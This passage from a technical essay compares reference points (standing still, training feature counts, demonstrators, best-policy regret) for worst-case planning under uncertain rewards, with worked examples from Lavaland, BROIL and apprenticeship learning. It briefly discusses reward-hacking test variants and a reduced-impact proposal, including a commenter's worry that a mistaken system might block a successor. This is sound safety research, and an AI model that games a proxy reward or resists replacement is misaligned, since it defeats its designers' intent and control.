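which is the return from standing still. If the robot on the ten-step map starts on dirt, standing still returns 1 under both hypotheses. The straight route then scores 5.3 or 0.3, the detour scores 3.6 either way, and the robot takes the detour. The colleague's encoding produces the same scores, because standing still now returns 51 under the ruinous-lava hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues like this reference because the robot stays put, or tries to, when it is very unsure about rewards. If lava had weight −10 and the map had no detour, the straight route would fall 4.7 below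 standing still in the worst case, and the robot would not set off.

The safety of this choice depends on where the robot starts, because a harm already present in the reference no longer counts as a loss. If the robot starts on a lava cell and the routes have the same feature counts as before, standing still returns −50 under the ruinous-lava hypothesis and 0 under the other. After subtraction, the straight route scores 51.3 or 6.3 and the detour 54.6 or 4.6. The robot chooses the straight route, which has the higher worst-case score but crosses more lava. The colleague's encoding gave the same numbers because it also set the value of lava to zero.

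The second candidate uses the feature counts from training:

$$c_i = w_i^\top\tilde\phi.$$

The robot then tries by default to match the features it would have collected in the training environment by following Alice's written reward. A special case makes the default visible. Suppose the hypotheses fill a ball of radius $r$ around the written weights $\tilde w$. The least favourable weights in the ball point directly away from the difference in feature counts, so the worst-case score is

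$$\tilde w^\top\big(\phi(\xi)-\tilde\phi\big) - r\,\big\lVert \phi(\xi)-\tilde\phi \big\rVert.$$

The planner maximizes the written reward minus a penalty of $r$ for each unit of distance from the training counts. When $r$ is large, it mostly tries to match those counts. If the start state is the reference instead, the formula is the same but distance is measured from standing still. The reference determines whether the robot moves toward its training behavior or toward standing still as its uncertainty grows.

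The third candidate takes the reference from the whole set of available trajectories:

$$c_i = \log\int \exp\big(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi.$$

This is the log normalizer of the maximum-entropy model, and subtracting it turns the score into $\log P(\xi \mid w_i)$, the log probability that someone with weights $w_i$ would follow $\xi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely describe the subtraction as controlling for the total amount of reward available. The planner searches for a trajectory that compares well with the other options under every hypothesis.

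### How the log normalizer relates to regret

Suppose there are $N$ trajectories, and multiply all weights by a factor $k$. A sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $N$ times as large, so

$$\max_\xi w^\top\phi(\xi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_\xi e^{k\,w^\top\phi(\xi)} \;\le\; \max_\xi w^\top\phi(\xi) + \frac{\log N}{k}.$$

As $k$ grows, the quantity in the middle approaches the best return available under $w$. In that limit, subtracting it from a trajectory's return gives minus the regret. The log normalizer is therefore a softened version of the best return, and planning with it is a softened form of minimizing the largest regret.

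On the ten-step map, with only the two routes available, the log normalizer is 6.47 if lava is harmless and 4.64 if it is ruinous. The best returns are 6.3 and 4.6. The worst score is −3.34 for the straight route and −1.87 for the detour. With exact regret, the worst scores would be −3.3 and −1.7, so both methods favor the detour.

When the weights are very small, the quantity in the middle is close to $\frac{1}{k}\log N$ plus the average return over all trajectories. The first term is the same under every hypothesis, so it does not affect the choice. The planner in effect compares each trajectory with the average one. Multiplying every weight by the same number moves the reference between the average and the best trajectory, so this method, unlike plain maximin, is sensitive even to a scale that all hypotheses share.

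The log normalizer also depends on the number of trajectories of each kind. In the earlier example, the agent must choose between safe, bold and wait. Their returns are 6, 10 and 3 under hypothesis A, and 5, 1 and 6 under hypothesis B. If each is a single trajectory, the worst scores are −4.0 for safe, −5.3 for bold and −7.0 for wait, so the agent plays safe. If there are instead ten slightly different ways to carry out bold, all with the same returns, the nine extra trajectories raise the normalizer by about 2.3 under A, where bold has the highest return, but barely change it under B, where bold has the lowest. The worst scores become −6.3 for safe and −5.4 for each version of bold, so the agent switches to bold. If all returns are then multiplied by 10, the agent goes back to safe. Under exact regret, the agent plays safe in all three cases.

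### When the agent can carry out the reference itself

Safe, bold and wait each won when their own returns became the zero points, and the same holds for any undominated reference that the agent can carry out. A robot that scores plans relative to standing still will only move when some plan is at least as good as standing still under every hypothesis. A cautious designer may want this, but the choice of reference then largely determines what the robot does.

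A dominated reference leaves the agent with a real choice, but still influences that choice. To show this, we can add a fourth policy, idle, which earns less than safe under both hypotheses, and measure the other policies against it. The table gives each policy's gain over idle under A and then under B, for three versions of idle.

| Idle's returns | safe | bold | wait | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
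| (2, 0) | (4, 5) | (8, 1) | (1, 6) | safe |
| (5.5, 0) | (0.5, 5) | (4.5, 1) | (−2.5, 6) | bold |
| (1, 4.5) | (5, 0.5) | (9, −3.5) | (2, 1.5) | wait |

Idle's returns affect which policy the agent picks, even though it never picks idle. If idle is already good under one hypothesis, the other policies have little to gain there, and maximin favors whichever policy gains most under that hypothesis. The choice also depends on the units of each hypothesis's returns. In the first row, multiplying B's returns by 10 changes the gains to (4, 50) for safe and (8, 10) for bold, so maximin picks bold.

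The deployed robot can always stand still, but it may be unable to reproduce the training counts, because they come from another environment. When it can match them exactly, the earlier argument applies and matching is a maximin choice. When it cannot, every plan may fall short, and the planner has to choose the least bad shortfall. A hypothesis that puts a high weight on something plentiful in training and scarce at deployment can then dominate the decision.

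Suppose, on the ten-step map, that the ruinous-lava hypothesis gives the target weight 1 and the harmless-lava hypothesis gives it weight 2. If the robot spent six training steps on the target and four on dirt, the straight route falls short of the training return by 5.1 at worst and the detour by 3.8, so the robot takes the detour. Now suppose the target was closer in training, and the robot spent nine steps on it and one on dirt. The straight route's largest shortfall is 7.8, under ruinous lava. The detour's is 9.5, under harmless lava, because that hypothesis gives the target more weight and the detour spends fewer steps there than the robot did in training. The robot now crosses the lava because Alice tested her reward on a map with a closer target, even though the deployment map and the two hypotheses are the same.

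### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole approach in gridworlds. Training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps had 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that planned for the worst case over the inferred posterior, measuring the share of runs in which each touched lava.

The first of the problem's four variants tests for negative side effects. The robot has an indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the training data don't determine the weight on lava. The second variant tests for reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that agree on every terrain in training, but at test time the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. The written reward could have relied on either sensor, so a cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognize.

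In the other two variants, the robot has no lava indicator. Each terrain's 50-dimensional observations are drawn from its own Gaussian distribution, and the designer forgets that lava exists. She specifies the reward either by fitting a linear predictor to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, or by training a classifier for those terrains and putting weights on its output.

The inferred posterior reduced contact with lava in both indicator variants, and the cautious robot also avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of raw observations. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with only the classes dirt, grass and target must label lava as one of them, so on a map with several lava cells, there is a fair chance it labels at least one as the target.

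The measure does not penalize excessive caution, so a robot that never left a safe starting cell would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot avoiding unfamiliar terrain will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that it will be necessary to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Before the main experiment they compared planners on the side-effect and reward-hacking features. The largest difference came from where the planner takes the minimum. It can do so once for the whole trajectory, or separately at each step:

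$$\min_i \sum_t w_i^\top\phi(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \min_i w_i^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The sum of the per-step minimums is never larger than the trajectory-wide minimum, because the least favourable hypothesis can change from step to step. If one hypothesis gives lava −5 and ice +5, and another gives the reverse, a route that crosses one cell of each returns 0 under both. The trajectory-wide minimum is 0, but the per-step minimums add up to −10, which is not the route's return under either hypothesis.

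The per-step minimum was nonetheless substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this comes from approximate inference. The planner uses a finite sample of weights from the posterior. The per-step minimum only needs one sampled hypothesis that assigns lava a terrible reward and another that does the same for ice. The trajectory-wide minimum needs a single hypothesis that assigns terrible rewards to every such terrain at once. If a tenth of the posterior makes lava terrible and an independent tenth makes ice terrible, a sample of 50 contains on average five hypotheses of each kind, but only 0.5 that do both. If this explanation is right, the advantage of the per-step method should shrink as the sample grows.

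Taking the per-step minimum can make the robot treat a loop as risky even when every hypothesis values it at zero, and a reference point does not fix this. Suppose two hypotheses agree on the return of every complete loop, but one includes an undiscounted shaping potential of 3 in state Y and 0 in state X. Going from X to Y and back earns +3 and −3 under the shaped hypothesis, and 0 and 0 under the other. The per-step minima sum to −3, although both hypotheses give the loop a return of zero. This kind of shaping depends on transitions, so it does not arise in Lavaland, where rewards depend only on the current cell.

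The choice of reference also made a substantial difference, and the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps. With only 5% lava, the robot can usually find a trajectory that resembles one available in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The result supports using the training counts when deployment adds a rare new feature to a familiar environment. The comparison did not test deployments where the robot's old behaviour is impossible.

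A later extension, *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), plans with the raw rewards and no reference point, although its summary of *Inverse Reward Design* mentions comparison with baseline features. It updates the posterior by asking a simulated human to choose between reward functions across batches of 12-by-12 gridworlds. The planner scores each cell by either the lowest reward among 10 or 100 sampled weight vectors, or the average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance across the sample.

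Subtracting the variance does not avoid the offset problem. In the example with credences 0.4 and 0.6, the average minus the variance is 5.16 for safe, −14.84 for bold and 2.64 for wait. Adding 10 to every return under B changes these scores to −8.04, 10.36 and −29.76, so the agent switches from safe to bold. The offset makes bold look predictable, because its two returns are now 10 and 11.

Liampas found that the variance penalty with coefficient 1 did best of the four methods on both regret and reward variance. In an example map, taking the minimum over 100 samples and using a penalty coefficient of 100 both kept the agent close to its start, which he attributes to the heavy penalty on variance and the small gain from moving on. He calls the general failure "blindness to success" and warns that an extreme penalty could favor a harmful action whose reward is certain.

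The way he introduced new features may have hidden the effect of the missing reference. Each new batch switched on features that had been zero in all previous environments, so zero stood for the familiar case. That is a sensible reference for caution, and the encoding supplied it automatically. The same is true of a lava indicator that is 1 for lava and 0 for everything else. Good results on such tasks do not show that a planner can do without a correction when the features are raw sensor readings, because zero has no particular meaning in those readings.

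### Giving the status quo value zero

Two years before *Inverse Reward Design*, a forum post had already proposed fixing the zero point, for AI systems meant to have little impact on the world. GreaterWrong, which provides an alternative interface to the LessWrong forum, lists *Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI* under the handle jessicata, dated 2 April 2015. The post starts from a set $V$ of utility functions, any of which might be the right one, and picks each function's offset so that shutting down immediately has expected value zero:

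$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(X) \mid O;\ \text{shut down}\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every } v \in V.$$

Here $X$ is the outcome and $O$ stands for observations about the actual world that the designers build in. The system then maximizes the lowest expected utility across the functions in $V$. Shutting down always scores zero, so the system acts only if the action's expected utility is at least zero under every function in $V$. If the true utility function is in $V$ and the system's forecasts are right, the designers can expect to be no worse off than if they had switched the system off, even though they do not know which function is the true one.

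If $V$ contains both $v$ and $-v$, whatever raises one lowers the other, so the minimum over $V$ never rises above zero and the system may do nothing at all. To get useful work from the system, the post adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of an ordinary objective $u$ to the minimum, which lets the system accept small losses under $V$ in exchange for progress on $u$.

The status quo here is a forecast of everything that would happen without the system, including whatever people would build later, whereas the start-state reference in Lavaland is a single cell that the robot can observe. The forecast handles a changing world better, since it does not attribute to the system a decline that would have occurred anyway, but it is much harder to compute. The post raises this concern, because the value of the status quo depends on matters such as how likely people are to build a beneficial AI later.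 The guarantee also holds only relative to $O$. If the designers know something that they left out of $O$, a plan that looks harmless to the system may look harmful to them.

A commenter objected that a mistaken utility function in the set could give the system a reason to prevent people from later building a successor without the mistake. The post's author answered that the status quo already includes people building that successor, so the system would do at least as well by the successor's values as the status quo does, provided the set includes those values. This answer depends on the set being broad, and a broader set makes the system more likely to do nothing.

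The other objection was that the system would focus on a utility function whose offset was far below the rest. The author replied that a shared zero at the status quo mostly prevents this, but conceded that some functions may be harder than others to raise above zero and would then take more resources. Suppose the system has 11 units of resources, and each unit raises $v_1$ by 1 or $v_2$ by 0.1. Maximin puts 1 unit into $v_1$ and 10 into $v_2$, which brings both to 1. Multiplying $v_2$ by 10 makes each unit of resources raise it by 1, so the system splits its resources evenly. The shared zero has removed the offset, and the remaining distortion comes from scale.

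### Counting only losses from the initial state

A related method uses the initial state as a ceiling. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train an agent that shares its environment with others who act after it has finished, as when students take turns in a kitchen. The agent is unsure what the others value, so it has a set of possible value functions $V$ with probabilities $P(V)$. Each gives the expected future return from the state $s'$ in which the agent stops. When it stops, the agent receives an extra reward, weighted by a "caring coefficient", that takes one of three forms:

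| What the extra reward measures | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected future return | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst-case future return | $\min_V V(s')$ |
| Losses from the initial state | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$ |

The worst-case form compares raw values across value functions, so offsets affect it as they affect plain maximin. The form that counts losses avoids this problem because adding $b$ to one value function adds $b$ to both terms inside its minimum, and the extra reward rises by $P(V)\,b$ wherever the agent stops.

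Suppose the returns of safe, bold and wait are the values of the states they lead to, and the initial state is worth 5 under A and 4 under B. Safe causes no loss under either hypothesis. Bold loses 3 under B, an expected loss of 1.8, and wait loses 2 under A, an expected loss of 0.8. The agent therefore prefers safe. Adding 10 to all of B's values, including the initial state's, changes none of these losses. Bold gets no credit for its large gain under A, because the minimum caps its value there at that of the initial state.

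An offset can still affect whether and when the agent stops. The agent collects the extra reward only on reaching a terminal state, so with discounting, a large positive offset makes it hurry and a large negative one makes it delay. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent might avoid finishing to escape a penalty. For the expected-return form, they prove that every optimal policy finishes if there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and at least one policy finishes.

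This version also gives up worst-case reasoning. It takes a probability-weighted average of losses across value functions, so multiplying one value function by 10 makes its losses count ten times as much. The agent's own reward can outweigh a severe loss under an unlikely value function, as with any agent that maximizes expected value. The kitchen experiments that compare the method with its baselines used the expected-return form, so they provide no evidence about whether the initial state is a good reference.

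In the preprint of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also point out that the agent might cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it, because the cap applies to each value function's total. If one value function covers everyone who uses the kitchen, an agent that breaks the oven and fills the pantry can leave the total at its initial level and receive no penalty, even though the person who wanted to bake is worse off.

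## Measuring gains over a demonstrator

Designers often have an example of the task done reasonably well, such as a person driving a car or steering a robot arm by hand. The agent can use that example as its reference point and score each policy by how much it gains over the demonstrator under the same hypothesis. If $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, the score of $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$ is

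$$J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_E).$$

This quantity is the baseline regret, and higher is better despite the name. Any offset in hypothesis $i$ appears in both terms and cancels. A policy that scores at least zero under every hypothesis is no worse than the demonstrator, whichever hypothesis is right. A score of zero means that the agent did the task as well as a competent demonstrator, whereas with standing still as the reference it would only mean that the agent did no worse than doing nothing.

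### Playing against the reward function

An early version appears in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), which posed the problem as a two-player game. Apprenticeship learning means learning to behave by watching an expert whose reward function is unknown. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had proposed finding a policy whose feature counts are close to the expert's. If the two sets of counts differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the reward's weight vector has length at most 1, the two returns also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound limits how much better the apprentice can do as well as how much worse, so an apprentice of a bad expert will be almost as bad.

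In Syed and Schapire's game, the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights:

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_{w}\; w^\top\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big), \qquad w_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $\mu_E$ holds the expert's feature counts. The score is linear in the weights, so the opponent can put all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the expert. The apprentice therefore maximizes its smallest gain on any single feature. The non-negative weights mean that the designer must know the sign of each feature and encode it so that more is better.

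The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent must commit to its weights first. The best policy for those weights then earns at least as much as the expert. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight away from the features on which that policy is furthest ahead of the expert. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's return is, with high probability, at least the expert's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

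A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so matching the expert exactly gives the best worst case. Syed and Schapire point out that $v^*$ becomes zero and the method mimics the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does. The apprentice needs to know the features' signs to improve on the expert.

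They tested this in a driving simulator with three lanes of traffic. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass, and each is 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Margin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Same as demonstrator | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
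| Slow, aims for cars and grass | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-roads per second | Same as demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions or off-roads |

The fast demonstrator already drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so no policy can beat it on every feature and $v^*$ is 0. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would have the same margin as the policy with half the collisions. The algorithm still reduces collisions because every policy in its mixture is optimized for weights that are positive on all three features.

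In the last row, Syed and Schapire set $\mu_E$ to zero, which turns the game into plain maximin. The result then depends on how they encoded the features. Suppose a fast driver touches another car in a tenth of all steps and has average feature values of 0.45, 0.5 and 1. A medium-speed driver without collisions has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. The medium-speed driver wins because its lowest value is 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the fast driver. If 1/2 is subtracted from the speed feature, the lowest values become 0.45 for the fast driver and 0.25 for the medium-speed driver, so the fast driver wins. When gains are measured over a demonstrator, the demonstrator's speed feature shifts by the same 1/2, so the subtraction cancels.

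### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

The opponent in the margin game may choose any weights in its set, including ones that contradict the demonstrations. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the set with a posterior distribution over reward hypotheses and soften the worst case. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

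where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's score under reward function $R$ and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent maximizes expected value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the posterior. (Brown and colleagues write $1-\alpha$ for this fraction.)

They solve this as a linear program, which requires a known environment with finitely many states and actions. The program's main variables are the occupancies $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Any non-negative $u$ corresponds to a policy if the visits to each state balance:

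$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,u(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s'.$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$. The right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. A return is just the sum of $r(s,a)\,u(s,a)$, which is linear in $u$. CVaR also fits into a linear program, because it equals

$$\max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\, \sigma - \psi_i)\Big).$$

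The policy wait from the earlier example returns 3 under A (credence 0.4) and 6 under B. For the worst half, the best $\sigma$ is 6. Only the return under A is below 6, by 3, so the result is $6 - (0.4 \times 3)/0.5 = 3.6$, which matches the CVaR computed before. After solving the program, the agent recovers its policy by dividing each $u(s,a)$ by the total for its state. Solving the program for a gridworld with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

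Brown and colleagues score a policy by either its plain return, $\psi_i = J_i(\pi)$, or its baseline regret, $\psi_i = J_i(\pi) - w_i^\top\hat\mu_E$, where $\hat\mu_E$ averages the discounted feature counts in the demonstrations. The two scores differ by one constant per hypothesis, so they lead to the same policy at $\lambda = 1$, and their policies can differ only through the CVaR term.

Plain return makes sense when the hypotheses already share a zero and a unit. Brown and colleagues use it for a factory deciding when to replace machine parts, where the costs of replacement and of ageing are uncertain. They draw 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and apply CVaR to the worst 1%. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaces parts, while at $\lambda = 0$ it sometimes replaces them in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always in the fourth. All the hypotheses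 contain costs for the same parts and the same damage, so bad outcomes can reasonably be compared across them.

### The red cells

Their second experiment changes only the offset. A gridworld has white and red cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration stays on white cells on its way to the exit, so it shows some preference for white over red but not how bad red is. It never visits the top right of the grid, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior, scaled each weight vector to length 1 and applied CVaR to the worst 5%.

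At $\lambda = 0$, the plain-return policy takes a shortcut through a red cell at the far right, while the baseline-regret policy avoids all red cells. As $\lambda$ rises, the baseline-regret policy becomes more likely to take the shortcut.

Two invented hypotheses show why. Under the first, the reward is −0.6 for a white cell and −0.8 for a red cell. Under the second, it is 0 for white and −1 for red. The shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, and the detour crosses five white cells. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut returns −2 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second, while the detour returns −3 and 0. The lowest return is −2 for the shortcut and −3 for the detour, so a maximin agent takes the shortcut. Because the first hypothesis also penalizes white cells, it gives both routes their lowest returns. It therefore determines the choice, and it favors leaving quickly.

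If the demonstrator also crossed five white cells, its returns are −3 and 0 under the two hypotheses. Subtracting these gives the shortcut scores of +1 and −1 and the detour scores of 0 and 0, so the agent takes the detour. The large penalty for white cells no longer counts against the agent, because the demonstrator incurred it too. The worst case for the shortcut is now the hypothesis under which red is much worse than white. Brown and colleagues explain their result in the same way. The plain-return policy must account for samples in which white has a large penalty and red only a slightly larger one, while baseline regret makes entering red riskier because the demonstrator never entered it.

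They compared both versions with two earlier methods. Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL) solves the margin game as a linear program. Brown and colleagues removed its assumption that the designer knows the signs of the features, and allowed any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The worst-case score then becomes

$$-\max_j \big|\mu_j(\pi) - \hat\mu_{E,j}\big|,$$

so the agent tries to copy the demonstrator's feature counts, as Syed and Schapire predicted for unknown signs. The resulting policy always avoids red but acts very randomly and does not always leave quickly, because leaving too soon would also be a mismatch. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the counts while keeping the policy as random as possible. Its policy sometimes crosses red cells and sometimes moves away from the exit.

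Both BROIL policies had clearly better returns than these two across the posterior. The plain-return policy had a flatter distribution of returns, and the baseline-regret policy had a better lower tail relative to the demonstrator, which is what each objective is designed to produce. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not pick a true reward function for the test, so the comparison shows that the choice of offset changes behaviour, but not which policy the demonstrator would have wanted. LPAL was also at a disadvantage because it did not use the posterior and had lost the sign information it needs to do more than copy the demonstrator.

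### Policy gradients and outperforming the demonstrator

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extend the method to continuous states and actions and to environments with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every hypothesis, and finds the $\sigma$ that gives the CVaR. It then improves the policy by following a weighted sum of the gradients for each hypothesis. The weight on hypothesis $i$ is

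$$p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\psi_i \le \sigma]\Big),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the hypothesis is in the worst tail and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator's return does not depend on the agent's policy, so subtracting it leaves every hypothesis's gradient unchanged. It affects learning only by changing which hypotheses are in the tail.

Javed and colleagues argue that baseline regret does not merely encourage imitation. With linear rewards, the score is

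$$\psi_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\big(\mu_j(\pi) - \hat\mu_{E,j}\big).$$

Uncertainty about a feature's weight creates risk only if the agent meets the feature more or less often than the demonstrator did, because otherwise the feature's term is zero. Suppose every hypothesis gives a piece of trash a weight of at least 0.3, while the weight of an unfamiliar surface ranges from −0.9 to 0.9. Collecting one more piece than the demonstrator adds at least 0.3 under every hypothesis, but one more step on the surface could subtract 0.9. A cautious agent would step on the surface as often as the demonstrator did and collect more trash. The agent relies on the posterior here as it relies on known signs in the margin game, and rankings of poor demonstrations can supply the evidence for the posterior.

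The experiments provide evidence for hedging between hypotheses, but they do not test this argument, because the main derivation and algorithm set the score to plain return. The task in TrashBot is to pick up trash while avoiding a gray border, and the simulated robot learns from three pairwise preferences between demonstrations. In Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target, and a region of unknown value that the demonstrations never entered sometimes blocks the way. In Atari Boxing, the game score is hits landed minus hits taken.

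| Task | Measure | PG-BROIL | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Trash collected | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 ± 1.8 |
| TrashBot | Steps in gray region | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| Reacher | Steps in target region | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| Reacher | Steps in uncertain region | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Boxing | Game score | 23.9 ± 13.5 | 1.7 ± 5.3 |

For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results at the best value of $\lambda$ (0.8 and 0.3), which somewhat favors the method. PG-BROIL's lead in Reacher is small relative to the spread, although the method closest to it on the target spent 13.5 steps in the uncertain region. In an appendix table for TrashBot with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 pieces of trash but spends 2.0 steps in the gray region, so its advantage in avoiding that region is less secure than its advantage in collecting trash.

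Offsets may have played a part in the TrashBot result. The robot's three features record being in the white area, being in the gray area and picking up trash, and each test episode lasts 100 steps. If every position is either white or gray, the return is

$$100\,w_{\text{white}} + (w_{\text{gray}} - w_{\text{white}})\,n_{\text{gray}} + w_{\text{trash}}\,n_{\text{trash}},$$

where $n$ counts the steps in gray or the pieces of trash. The first term is the same for every policy. It can amount to tens of points, while eight pieces of trash add at most 8, so the weight on white largely decides which hypotheses form the worst 5%. Javed and colleagues credit the robot's success to hypotheses with negative weights on white, under which it gains nothing by staying there. Subtracting a demonstrator's return over 100 steps would remove the first term, and other hypotheses would probably form the tail.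 The robot might do better or worse as a result, and the published numbers don't settle it.

### When the demonstrator is weak or unrepresentative

The offset cancels only if the demonstration and the policy run for the same number of steps. Suppose the process never ends, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and one hypothesis includes a constant $c$ in the reward at every step. The constant adds $20c$ to the policy's return but only about $12.8c$ to the return of a demonstration that stops after 20 steps, so subtracting the demonstration's return leaves an offset of about $7.2c$. Syed and Schapire's guarantee requires trajectories long enough that the return cut off at the end is small. For an error of 0.01 at this discount factor, they need about 152 steps.

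Changing the demonstrator can also reverse the decision, even if the hypotheses stay the same. The table shows each route's gain over the demonstrator under the first and then the second of the two invented hypotheses about white and red cells.

| Demonstrator's route | Shortcut | Detour | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five white cells | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | detour |
| Two white cells | (−0.8, −1) | (−1.8, 0) | shortcut |
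| Two red and three white cells | (1.4, 1) | (0.4, 2) | shortcut |

In the second row, the demonstrator avoided red just as carefully but started nearer the exit. The agent cannot match such a short walk, so expensive white cells become its main worry and it crosses the red cell. In the third row, the demonstrator was careless, and crossing one red cell is an improvement under both hypotheses. A full Bayesian agent would also treat the careless demonstration as evidence that red is less harmful, which would push it further towards the shortcut. (The training feature counts have the same weakness as a reference when the deployment map has a different layout.)

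A good demonstrator creates a different problem, which is that the agent may just copy it. Copying is a maximin choice if the agent can carry out the demonstrator's policy and no other policy dominates it, as proved earlier. BROIL can avoid this by putting enough weight on expected value. Suppose that wait is the demonstrator's policy in the three-policy example. Safe then gains 3 under A and loses 1 under B, so its expected gain is 0.6 and its CVaR over the worst half is −1. The agent chooses safe over copying the demonstrator only when $\lambda$ is above 0.625. Adding 10 to every return under B doesn't change these gains, but multiplying B's returns by 10 changes safe's expected gain to −4.8, and the agent then copies the demonstrator at every value of $\lambda$.

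Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, identified a related scale problem in Abbeel and Ng's method. They consider an apprentice that matches the expert on one feature and falls short by $\varepsilon$ on another. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the features have equal weight, and the expert's counts are 1 on the matched feature and 0 on the other, the apprentice earns 99% of the expert's return. If the other feature's values should have been 1,000 times larger, the apprentice's return is −9 times the expert's. The margin game has the same problem because its opponent can put all the weight on one feature, whose unit then sets the scale of the hypothesis.

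Neu and Szepesvári also ran an experiment in 10-by-10 gridworlds, measuring the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities. When they mixed the features with a random matrix, the error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 to 0.070, while their natural-gradient method stayed near zero. The rise is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.148 on the original features, so the algebra is stronger evidence than these averages. Their method avoids the problem by fitting the expert's actions directly, but it therefore does not compare returns across hypotheses.

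*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) requires every candidate reward to have the same mean and standard deviation under a reference policy. This has a similar effect, although the reference need not be a demonstrator. Because the means are equal, worst-case return and worst-case gain over the reference policy rank policies in the same order. The shared standard deviation sets the unit, so a gain of 1 equals one standard deviation of the reference policy's reward under every candidate.

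## Regret against the best policy under each hypothesis

A demonstrator is an outside yardstick, and a poor one if the demonstration was careless or took place on a different map. Each reward hypothesis also supplies its own yardstick, the best return that any available policy could earn if that hypothesis were true. A policy's regret under hypothesis $i$ is its shortfall from that best return:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi).$$

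Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. Regret against the best policy is never negative, and lower is better, unlike baseline regret, which measures gains over a demonstrator. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis raises the best return by the same amount, so the regrets do not change.

| Policy | Returns under (A, B) | Regrets under (A, B) | Largest regret |
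|---|---|---|---|
| safe | (6, 5) | (4, 1) | 4 |
| bold | (10, 1) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| wait | (3, 6) | (7, 0) | 7 |

The best return is 10 under A and 6 under B. Measured against these, safe has the smallest worst-case regret, so the minimax-regret agent picks safe. Adding 10 to every return under B raises the best return there to 16 and leaves all six regrets unchanged. The agent therefore still picks safe, whereas the maximin agent switched to bold.

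Minimax regret is the same as maximin after subtracting the best return under each hypothesis, which is 10 under A and 6 under B. No single policy earns both of those returns, so the agent can't match this reference point by copying a policy, as it could with a demonstrator. The result still depends on the units of reward, since multiplying B's returns by 10 changes the choice to wait.

### The case for regret in statistics

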